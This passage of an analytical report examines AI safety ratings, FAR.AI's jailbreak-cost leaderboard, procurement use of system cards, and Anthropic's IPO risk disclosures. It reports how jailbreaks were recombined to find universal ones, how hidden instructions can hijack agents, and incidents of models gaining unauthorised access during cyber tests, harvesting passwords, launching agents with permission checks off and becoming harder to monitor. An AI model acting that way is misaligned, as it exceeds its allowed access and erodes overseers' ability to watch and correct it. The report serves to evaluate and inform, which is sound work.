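Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, which go well beyond safety to include training data, computing power and how people use the models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) notes that the May 2024 edition used information supplied by developers, which gave it depth but made it dependent on their cooperation. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in that edition to about 40 in December 2025, though Stanford had added indicators and companies in between. In the later edition, IBM scored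 95 and xAI scored 14.

Mamirov and colleagues replaced the human readers with language models. Their software searches the web for a model's documentation, and three language models decide by majority vote whether each topic is covered in detail, mentioned or absent. Safety evaluation carries 25% of the weight, and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, carry 20%. xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta scored about 80%, and smaller providers mostly scored between 40% and 65%. The biggest gaps were in what developers published about deception, hallucinations and child safety.

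Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3, so someone could rescore every company each week. That would help catch silent revisions that make a score out of date. Stelling and colleagues, for instance, scored the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The automated method measures only whether a developer has covered a topic, so a company can earn full marks for describing its jailbreak tests in detail even if the model failed them.

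### Testing the models instead

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tests the models by attacking them and does not use the developers' documents. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains how its researchers split known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) into components, then used software to recombine them into a vast range of attacks. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They count an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as hacking, and they estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

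The researchers needed $58 to develop an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field they tested, and $24 to develop one for hacking alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost them less than $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

These prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and warns that a model with no known universal jailbreak is not certified secure. The test covers only deliberate misuse, so a model could pass it and still deceive its own developer. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer tracker that compares how models behave as autonomous agents. It also found large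 differences. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did worst.

### How far the rankings agree

Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second in both the AI Safety Index and the scores from Stelling and colleagues, and the two companies' models were the ones that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. The agreement between the Index and Stelling and colleagues' scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence SaferAI supplied, although its own reviewers did the grading.

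The projects disagree about how Google DeepMind compares with Meta. The institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead, while Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They explain that Meta's framework commits it more explicitly to modelling risks and monitoring released models, whereas Google relies on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also considered matters outside the frameworks, such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Google's written promises seem weaker than its other safety work.

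But Google's other work did not make its model hard to jailbreak. The institute scored Google DeepMind only 0.27 points below OpenAI, yet finding a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's model would cost an attacker at least 46 times as much as finding one for Google's.

The ratings disagree most about xAI, which in late 2025 scored about 80% in the AI Transparency Atlas and 14 out of 100 in Stanford's index. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which the Atlas weights heavily. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade, and FAR.AI's leaderboard puts it last of four developers because its model was the easiest to break. A buyer who relied on the Atlas would still place xAI among the best developers. The Atlas result should carry the least weight in a judgement about safety, since it depends only on which subjects a developer's documents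 cover.

### Four editions of the index

If grades influence companies, the companies' scores should improve over time, especially on the points reviewers criticised. The institute's earlier editions are *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
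| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The first edition used 42 indicators and the others between 33 and 37, so the large gains in the first half of 2025 may be partly due to the change of method. In the year since then, Anthropic has gained 0.02 points. Scores lower in the ranking have varied more. DeepSeek nearly tripled its score and then lost more than half of it, without ever publishing a safety framework. In the latest edition, reviewers disagreed about how to grade governance at companies that disclose almost nothing. Some saw little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reported whistleblowing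 incidents either. The panel had also changed since December, when it had eight reviewers. Two had left and one had joined. If DeepSeek's score can move by half a point in this way, Meta's rise of 0.22 and xAI's fall of 0.52 could be partly noise.

Meta did publish a more detailed framework. It also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which it had not done in December, when the institute advised it to. But there are other explanations for the framework. The institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and reviewers observed that Meta's attitude to risk had shifted after a change of leadership.

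xAI went the other way and stopped answering the survey. Answering is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company's grade depends partly on how it treats the people grading it. Judging by the letters, the whole information-sharing domain accounts for about 0.1 of Meta's gain and 0.17 of xAI's loss. The survey indicator alone therefore can't explain most of either change, though survey answers also provide evidence for other domains. xAI's governance grade fell from D to F as well.

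Max Tegmark, the institute's president, sees participation as a sign of influence. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported his view that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, with four of the five American companies responding at the time. He later told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Tegmark is well placed to hear about them, but he has an interest in the index mattering, and neither story quotes a company confirming his claims. Three of seven companies answered the survey in July 2025, five of eight that December, and five of nine in July 2026, so participation has not grown since the end of 2025.

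The most promising case for real influence involves whistleblowing. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI already had. By December, the institute reported that Anthropic had shared more details and promised a public version, and by July 2026 the policy was public. The advice was specific and came before the change, which is consistent with influence. However, SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, became law during the same period, and Anthropic might have published the policy anyway. OpenAI's earlier decision to publish had a clearer cause. According to the institute, OpenAI published its policy only after journalists revealed how restrictive its non-disparagement clauses were.

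Companies have ignored much of the harder advice. In December 2025 the institute told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds measurable, and it repeated the advice to all three in July 2026. It has asked Z.ai for a safety framework in three consecutive editions. In July 2025 it advised xAI to strengthen its draft framework to match the efforts of Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI published the final version the next month, and Stelling and colleagues found that the company had removed specific capability thresholds from the draft. Companies seem more willing to answer a questionnaire or publish an existing policy than to accept a limit on what they can build or release.

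### Weaker promises and higher grades

Between the last two editions, the index failed to penalise a retreat that its reviewers considered serious. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

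Even so, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between December and July, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Anthropic had dropped its most demanding promise, the pause, but reviewers had many other commitments to weigh. They gave the company credit for its detailed definitions and risk tiers and for bringing in outsiders to review its risk reports. A reasonable reviewer might think those additions worth more than a promise the company might never have kept.

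This is awkward for an index that aims, in the Future of Life Institute's words, at "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The written findings did put pressure on the companies, and Axios led its story with the weakened pledges. But a reader who looked only at the letter grades would not have learned that the pledges had been weakened.

### Whether anyone acts on the grades

The index reaches journalists. The Future of Life Institute lists nearly twenty headlines for the July edition, several of them about companies backing away from safety promises. There seems to be no public example of a customer choosing a supplier, an investor buying or selling shares, or a legislature drafting a law because of one of its grades, though some may use the grades without saying so publicly.

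So far, raters have mainly suggested how others could use their ratings. Stelling and colleagues expect that regulators could use ratings to look for gaps in the frameworks, investors to gauge their exposure to risk, and companies building on the models to check what liabilities they might inherit. FAR.AI proposes that governments require its Minimal Standard for Safeguards when they buy AI. The standard lists attacks that a model should withstand and draws entirely on defences that other developers already use. A purchasing officer could apply a pass mark like this more easily than a grade such as C+, which doesn't indicate whether a product is safe enough for a particular job.

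The law has influenced the index more visibly than the other way around. Staff now add relevant parts of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, an Illinois law and the European Code to the grading sheets as background for reviewers.

### Objections to the grades

The Future of Life Institute lets reviewers decide how much each indicator matters, and not every reviewer grades every domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks without having published one, because reviewers gave them some credit for their safety teams. The institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency, but argues that experts should be free to emphasise what they consider critical and that confidentiality encourages candid grades. Fixed weights, like those of Stelling and colleagues, let readers see where judgement entered, though someone still has to choose the weights and decide whether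 a vague paragraph deserves 25% or 50%. The institute could provide some of this transparency by publishing the unrounded domain scores and the spread of grades without naming reviewers.

Axios raised a different concern, that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, whose general counsel disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex affair. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing now concern a company's response to the institute's own projects. One covers the survey, and the other covers whether the company has endorsed a call like the statement against developing superintelligence, for which the institute gathered signatures in October 2025.

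The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. Reviewers who worry about AI can also still be right about which company tests its models more thoroughly. The panel's outlook probably affects how low the grades are more than how the companies rank, since Stelling and colleagues and FAR.AI also found Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of xAI. This makes the ranking easier to trust than the letter grades. The institute should still drop the superintelligence indicator, because a company can disclose everything about its models and disagree with the statement.

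SaferAI has its own conflict of interest, because it helped G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that SaferAI then ranked third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, so sceptical readers know to check G42's marks.

The most serious objection to these ratings is that they reward paperwork. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are true. It also cannot always tell a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little. It does not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Relying on disclosure may disadvantage Chinese companies more than others, since they operate under binding state rules and have less of a tradition of publishing voluntary policies. To compensate, the institute gives reviewers a summary of those rules.

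Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, because the businesses that use its models can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair point about the systems that customers end up running, but it is less persuasive for severe misuse, because someone who downloads a model to cause harm will not add controls.

Stelling and colleagues concede that their method measures whether a commitment exists and cannot detect when a company has set a threshold too high. They argue that companies ought to document their risk management practices publicly, so a framework with a low score, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. That is a good reason to score documents, but a high score may still overstate what a company does. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share its test results, and a project that scores only its framework would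 still give it credit for that commitment.

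## Business and government customers

Unlike raters and watchdogs, customers can stop paying a supplier. They can also question it before they sign, write its answers into a contract and check them again at renewal, without having to persuade an attorney general to act. So far they seem to use this power mainly to protect their data and make sure the product works.

### Where a safety document could enter a purchase

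Companies seldom publish how they buy AI. According to *Managing AI Risk* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, many companies vet AI suppliers under the policies they already used for other suppliers. The US Department of Energy has published its procedure in a letter to its contracting staff, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). A careful private buyer would follow much the same steps.

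| Step | What the buyer mainly checks | How a system card or safety framework could help |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | What the product is for and how much harm an error could do | Weaknesses reported in the card could put the product in a higher risk category |
| Questionnaire or request for bids | Features, price, certifications, documentation | The supplier can submit the card as an answer |
| Security and privacy review | Where data goes, who can see it, how the system resists attack | The card may report how often attackers hijacked the model |
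| Trial | Accuracy on the buyer's own work | Failures in the card suggest what to test |
| Contract | Liability, rights over data, notice of changes | The buyer can make a promise from the framework binding |
| Renewal | Cost, use, performance | New cards and framework versions show what has got worse |

At the Department of Energy, the office that wants the product first assesses its likely effects on privacy, security and civil rights. If the system is high-impact, the chief AI officer must approve the purchase in writing. The request for bids should then cover eight items, one of which is "model documentation and transparency disclosures". A system card is an obvious document to send for this item. The other items include minimum accuracy, security certifications and a plan for testing bias.

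A safety document could matter most as part of a contract. A system card or framework is not ordinarily a promise to a particular customer, but the department's standard clause requires suppliers to keep their documentation of known risks up to date. Suppliers must also give advance written notice of any change to the model or its safety policies that is likely to affect the outputs the government uses. If a supplier breaks the clause and doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment.

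A private customer could require a developer by contract to follow a named version of the developer's safety framework. The customer could then sue over a breach itself, whereas under SB 53 only the California Attorney General can do so. Most small customers, though, have to accept a developer's standard terms.

In an article on the AI Safety Index, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the trade publication eWeek told procurement teams to ask suppliers for current test results, independent testing and an explanation of any material change to their safety commitments. The last request would cover the silent revisions that Zhu measured.

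### The GovAI FactSheet

The most detailed evidence on what buyers get from such documents comes from American state and local governments. In 2023 a group of them founded the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 member organisations. The coalition's AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open-ended questions for suppliers about how a system works, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the supplier manages its risks. Hundreds of suppliers and more than 300 public bodies have used it.

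*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, draws on 39 completed sheets and about 20 hours of interviews with nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the sheets on a three-point scale, using criteria that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, had published for judging public-sector AI.

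Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got full marks on that. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, though 18 of them named a way of measuring performance.

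The numbers that suppliers did give were hard to use. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", so a city could not tell what the questions were or how serious the wrong answers would be. Another, asked about performance, said that staff spent 70 to 90% less time writing reports. None of the suppliers reported results on a public dataset, so an agency could not compare two products.

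Agencies and suppliers used the sheets for three purposes that were hard to reconcile. One was advertising. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed sheets, and one supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Some buyers were content with advertising. A finance specialist for a small city said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product solved the problem.

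Other agencies tried to judge quality from the sheets and mostly could not. They often relied instead on certificates such as SOC 2, an audit of a company's security controls, which shows little about whether a model is accurate or biased. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete. Agency staff also told the researchers that they might lack the expertise to interpret more technical answers.

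The third purpose was to start a conversation, and Kuehnert and colleagues think the sheets do this best. Suppliers hold back in writing because public records laws could let competitors see their answers. But an agency can use even a vague answer to decide what to ask next. If a supplier writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. One privacy specialist described a supplier that had answered candidly, if imperfectly, because it trusted the agency not to use its answers against it. The researchers therefore advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone, and to add pilots, independent audits and exchanges of experience between governments.

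They explain convincingly why the written answers are thin. They have less evidence that conversation produces better ones, because they relied on interviewees' accounts and did not follow purchases to see whether the follow-up questions changed a decision. They also volunteered in the coalition and recruited partly through it, so they may have met more cooperative suppliers and more diligent agencies than usual.

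### How far this applies to frontier developers

None of the suppliers in the interviews had more than 200 employees. Frontier developers disclose much more. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, for example, includes performance results. The finding about missing numbers therefore doesn't apply to them.

The finding about training data does apply to frontier developers. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes the training data only in broad categories, such as information publicly available on the internet. Like the smaller suppliers, frontier developers report on themselves in public and have reasons to protect their methods and make a good impression.

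Many public bodies use frontier models only through a supplier's product. Suppliers that had built on models such as GPT-4 told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't answer questions about the training data because they lacked the information. Some wanted the form to offer standard entries for common models. Linking to the developer's system card would provide some of the missing information with little effort, but it wouldn't cover the instructions, data and tools that the supplier had added, which can change how the model behaves.

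The advice to treat disclosure as the start of a conversation probably carries over least to frontier developers. A city can call a 30-person company and get an answer from its chief executive. It is unlikely to get the same attention from OpenAI, although a federal department might.

### What federal agencies must ask for

Since December 2025, federal agencies buying a language model have had to ask bidders for "model, system, and/or data cards", along with an acceptable use policy, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad outputs. The rule comes from *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) known as M-26-04. The Energy Department's letter puts the rule into practice.

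An agency that wants more information can ask about the model's hidden instructions, its content filters and the developer's tests for political bias. Agencies should also make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation.

The memorandum carries out President Trump's order on "woke AI" and was not written with catastrophic risk in mind. Agencies need the documents to check that a model is truthful and ideologically neutral. The Fable 5.1 card covers political bias in only part of one chapter, and an official who read only what the memorandum requires could skip the chapters on weapons and hacking. However, a footnote lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly to compare bids if they announce this in the request, so an agency could already score bidders on their safety testing.

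M-26-04 will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for requesting the documents and reminded them that compliance is mandatory. M-26-04 exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. The Energy Department has also exempted, for now, the type of contract under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. Some of those laboratories design nuclear weapons, so the exemptions cover some of the buyers best able to judge a chapter on weapons.

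The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, has taken a somewhat different approach. Its new clause took effect on 19 October and mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause is chiefly about protecting government data, but it also has three provisions that matter for safety:

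- A supplier must report within seven days any material change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails.
- The government may run its own automated tests of the model, including tests of safety.
- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.

The clause also overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Few private customers could insist on such a term. The seven-day notice may be the most useful provision because it covers changes to the model itself. Developers do not always announce even changes to their frameworks. But the supplier decides which changes are material, and a reseller may not know that the developer has changed anything.

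Agencies have published little about what they do with the cards they collect. Hickok notes that the budget office set no minimum level of detail and left suppliers to evaluate themselves. She interviewed more than 20 public purchasing staff, who all wanted independent evaluations. Yet the government had acknowledged that its shared AI platform, USAi, had no "guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers".

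xAI shows how little a poor disclosure can matter. The company's belated card for Grok 4 acknowledged political bias but, in Hickok's view, gave no meaningful detail on what xAI was doing about it. In September 2025 xAI signed an 18-month contract to supply Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each. Its card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias", the very subject on which M-26-04 wants information. Hickok's organisation was among several that urged the budget office to act on Grok, so she is a party to the dispute. As of March 2026, the administration was expanding its use of the model.

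### Whether a card has ever cost a developer a sale

Examples of a named buyer rejecting, delaying or restricting a frontier model because of its system card are hard to find. Buyers rarely explain publicly why they turned down a supplier, so there may be some cases, and a thorough search of bank and hospital guidance might find one. The public evidence suggests that the cards are at most one input among several.

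Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, runs an AI service for its students and staff. When it considers adding a model, it reviews the developer's system card along with outside research and audit reports, according to *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025). It then writes its own card, because users rarely have the time or expertise to read the originals. Fontys's card covers where the data goes, how long logs are kept, what makes the output unreliable, what the model costs and which alternatives exist, but it does not cover severe risks.

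*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that a firm choosing a model needs evidence beyond the developer's own scores, which may be selective or hard to compare. It found that model rankings changed substantially from one area of banking to another. A bank would therefore learn more from testing a model on its own work than from the general benchmarks in a model card.

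American hospitals are about to lose their right to something like a system card. Since January 2025, certified health record software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who funded it and how its makers tested it (Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the list). The federal health IT office, ONC, removed the requirement in October 2026 through a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which takes effect around the end of December. When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which disputes the reasoning. These tools are narrower than frontier models, but the case shows that a disclosure requirement is easier to repeal when nobody can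 point to a decision it changed.

Users of free models don't seem to reward good documentation either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compared models' download counts with how often their model cards used words related to governance. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how often those words appeared. Counting words is a crude way to measure quality, and people who download a free model are not quite customers, but a strong preference for well-documented models would probably have shown up.

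The best-known case of a large buyer dropping a frontier developer came in early 2026, when the US government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The dispute reportedly began when the Pentagon insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes", according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The government was objecting to limits on how it could use the model, not to anything in a system card.

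### Why buyers read for other things

A survey described in Fortune (2026) found that business buyers would tolerate almost no errors in finance, legal work and compliance. They also worried about data leaks and wanted to see a product work on their own data before committing. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card has no chapter on data storage, service reliability or who pays when the model makes a costly mistake. Buyers get that information from contracts, security certificates and trials.

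Much of the card covers harms that would fall mostly on people other than the customer. Suppose a law firm reads that a model could help an amateur make a known biological weapon. If the firm drops the model, it pays to switch and may get a worse product, but it hardly protects anyone, because an attacker can still buy access. So the firm may have little reason to act even if it understands the card perfectly. Safeguards may even put some buyers off, such as a vaccine company whose legitimate questions the model refuses to answer.

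This reasoning fits a government less well, because protecting the public from a pandemic is part of its job. It also buys enough for developers to notice. Officials chose to focus federal purchasing rules on neutrality and data, and they could extend the rules to severe risks without a new law.

### When the buyer is the one harmed

Buyers have a much stronger reason to read about AI agents, which can send emails, change files and run code on a customer's systems. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads, and the agent may then hand over confidential data. The chapters on hijacking and alignment make up 29% of the Fable 5.1 card, and most of what they cover is directly relevant to a company about to give an agent access to its network.

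At Anthropic, the model very rarely started other agents with their permission checks switched off. If it did this at a customer, the customer's files would be at risk. OpenAI's admission that Astra has become harder to monitor also matters to anyone who relies on monitoring to catch mistakes. The attack on Hugging Face during an OpenAI test shows that agents can also harm a company that isn't running them. A customer whose agent did something similar might have to repair its own systems and face claims from the victim, and its insurance might not cover this if the policy excludes AI.

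Many organisations are poorly prepared to halt an AI system quickly. In a poll by ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could do so after a security incident, and only 32% thought they could do it within an hour. An organisation that cannot stop an agent quickly has more reason to learn beforehand how the agent tends to fail.

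A buyer could act on these chapters without rejecting the model, for example by keeping the agent away from payroll, requiring a person to approve each outgoing payment, or waiting for a version that resists hijacking better. Such decisions would rarely become public, so system cards may influence customers more in this area than public evidence shows. The buyer would still have to test its own set-up, because the developer tested the model with different tools and permissions.

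Developers also have a commercial reason to make agents harder to hijack, since customers who lose data will complain or leave. Developers have no comparable reason to reduce the risk of a biological attack by a stranger. Customers are therefore likely to press hardest on the risks that developers would have worked on anyway.

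## Investors and insurers

If a frontier model causes a costly accident, the developer's shareholders lose money and its insurers may have to pay claims, so both have a financial reason to find out how likely an accident is before they invest or issue a policy. More evidence of what investors are told has been available since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### How a safety finding could affect a share price

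A share is worth roughly what investors expect the company to earn in future, discounted for delay and uncertainty, so a safety finding affects the price if it changes those expectations. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* mentions several ways this could happen, including lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower launches and lost trust among business customers.

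Even a serious finding may have too small an effect on a developer's share price to notice. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, and investors conclude from its new system card that a delayed launch will cost it $10 billion in profit. Its shares should fall by about 0.7%, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary daily movements of a technology stock. An alarming finding might even raise the price. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview largely because it was good at hacking, an investor could have concluded that the company had a very valuable product.

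Share prices also leave out most of the harm from a catastrophe, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. If that $1.5 trillion company had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage and going bankrupt, the expected damage would be $100 billion, but its shareholders' expected loss would be only $15 billion. Pension and index funds have more reason to worry, since they own shares in most other large companies and would bear some of the remaining damage through those shares.

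Investors in a private funding round can ask for unpublished test results under a confidentiality agreement. If the results lead them to offer a lower price or end the talks, outsiders will probably never know.

### How a prospectus differs from a system card

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of it is the prospectus, which informs buyers about the business and its risks.

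| | System card | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model, or a few related ones | The whole company |
| Main content | Test results and safeguards | Finances, control of the company, and threats to its value |
| When it appears | Usually on the day of release | Usually weeks before the shares go on sale |
| Whose losses count | Anyone's | The shareholders' |
| Who can sue over a false statement | California's Attorney General, under SB 53 | People who bought the shares, and the SEC |

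Anthropic published its S-1 prospectus 23 days before it set a price, so investors had time to read the warnings and decide not to buy.

The legal liability is also much larger than under SB 53, where the largest fine is $1 million per violation. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact needed to avoid misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* puts the total raised at $81.3 billion, which implies about 980 million shares. If Anthropic had hidden a serious incident and the shares fell to $60 when it came out, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in all. Anthropic could reduce that sum by showing that part of the fall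 had other causes.

The State of AI, a news site, argues that this liability makes the warnings in a prospectus more significant than Anthropic's earlier talk of existential risk, which carried little risk for the company and helped its reputation. This is partly right, but companies mainly face liability for hiding dangers, so their lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, however unlikely. A statement that something "could" happen is therefore weak evidence that the company expects it. Investors can learn much more from a description of an incident that did happen.

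Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders could also sue over a false statement in a system card. They would have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement affected the price they paid for their shares. However, American courts often dismiss shareholders' claims about vague or aspirational statements, so a framework full of phrases like "may consider" would protect a company from its investors' claims as well as the Attorney General's.

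### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing to the SEC, and it published the full filing on 26 October. The risk section has 69,800 words, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The next longest in her comparison of technology companies was the quantum computing company Quantinuum's, at 50,400 words, and Meta's had 15,600. Anthropic's risk section is also longer than its entire Fable 5.1 system card.

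Anthropic says in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also describes a more specific problem. Anthropic's models write a large share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. These warnings concern models used inside the company, and state law does not require a public report on that use.

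The filing also discloses that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Mills reports. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more passwords, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had set them.

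Anthropic treats its own safety commitments partly as a business risk. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company says it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if testing shows that more work is needed, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relations. The disclosure is honest and gives shareholders fair warning, but it also shows how a shareholder might come to see a strict safety framework as a problem.

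Mills calls the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it as closely as he reads system cards and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and what it would give up for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. The two are probably using different comparisons. Few companies have ever told investors that their product might threaten humanity, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

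Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the more basic criticism that a prospectus covers harm only when it might cost the company money. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam, and found that the filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of professional skills. He wants the company to publish a second document on risks to everyone else. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already contain much of this information for severe risks, but little on the slower harms in his register.

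He also points to a warning that Anthropic's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If a developer goes public, its lawyers will therefore check system cards more carefully for false claims, but may also advise staff to leave out an embarrassing result or describe it more vaguely.

### What analysts asked, and what shareholders can do

Before Anthropic's S-1 came out, Morningstar told investors to check it for information on serious safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring. A reader of system cards would look for similar information. Morningstar also wanted to know whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earned from its best models.

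In June, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, focused on Anthropic's governance, which it scored at 8.0. It said the filing could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, depending on whether the founders would control the company through special shares and what would happen to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help protect its public mission. These questions matter for safety because they decide who could overrule a risky release, but an analyst can answer them without reading any test results.

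Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Outside shareholders who dislike a safety decision can therefore do little except sell. Other developers' shareholders are in a similar position. In 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Alphabet and Meta, where founders hold extra votes, to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Both proposals failed.

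### Whether prices moved

Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong despite the warnings. The company had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but charged $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in its last private round in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Between that round and the offering, it had disclosed the break-ins and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. The shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, 19 November, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The bank Needham recommended buying and set a target of $150, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026).

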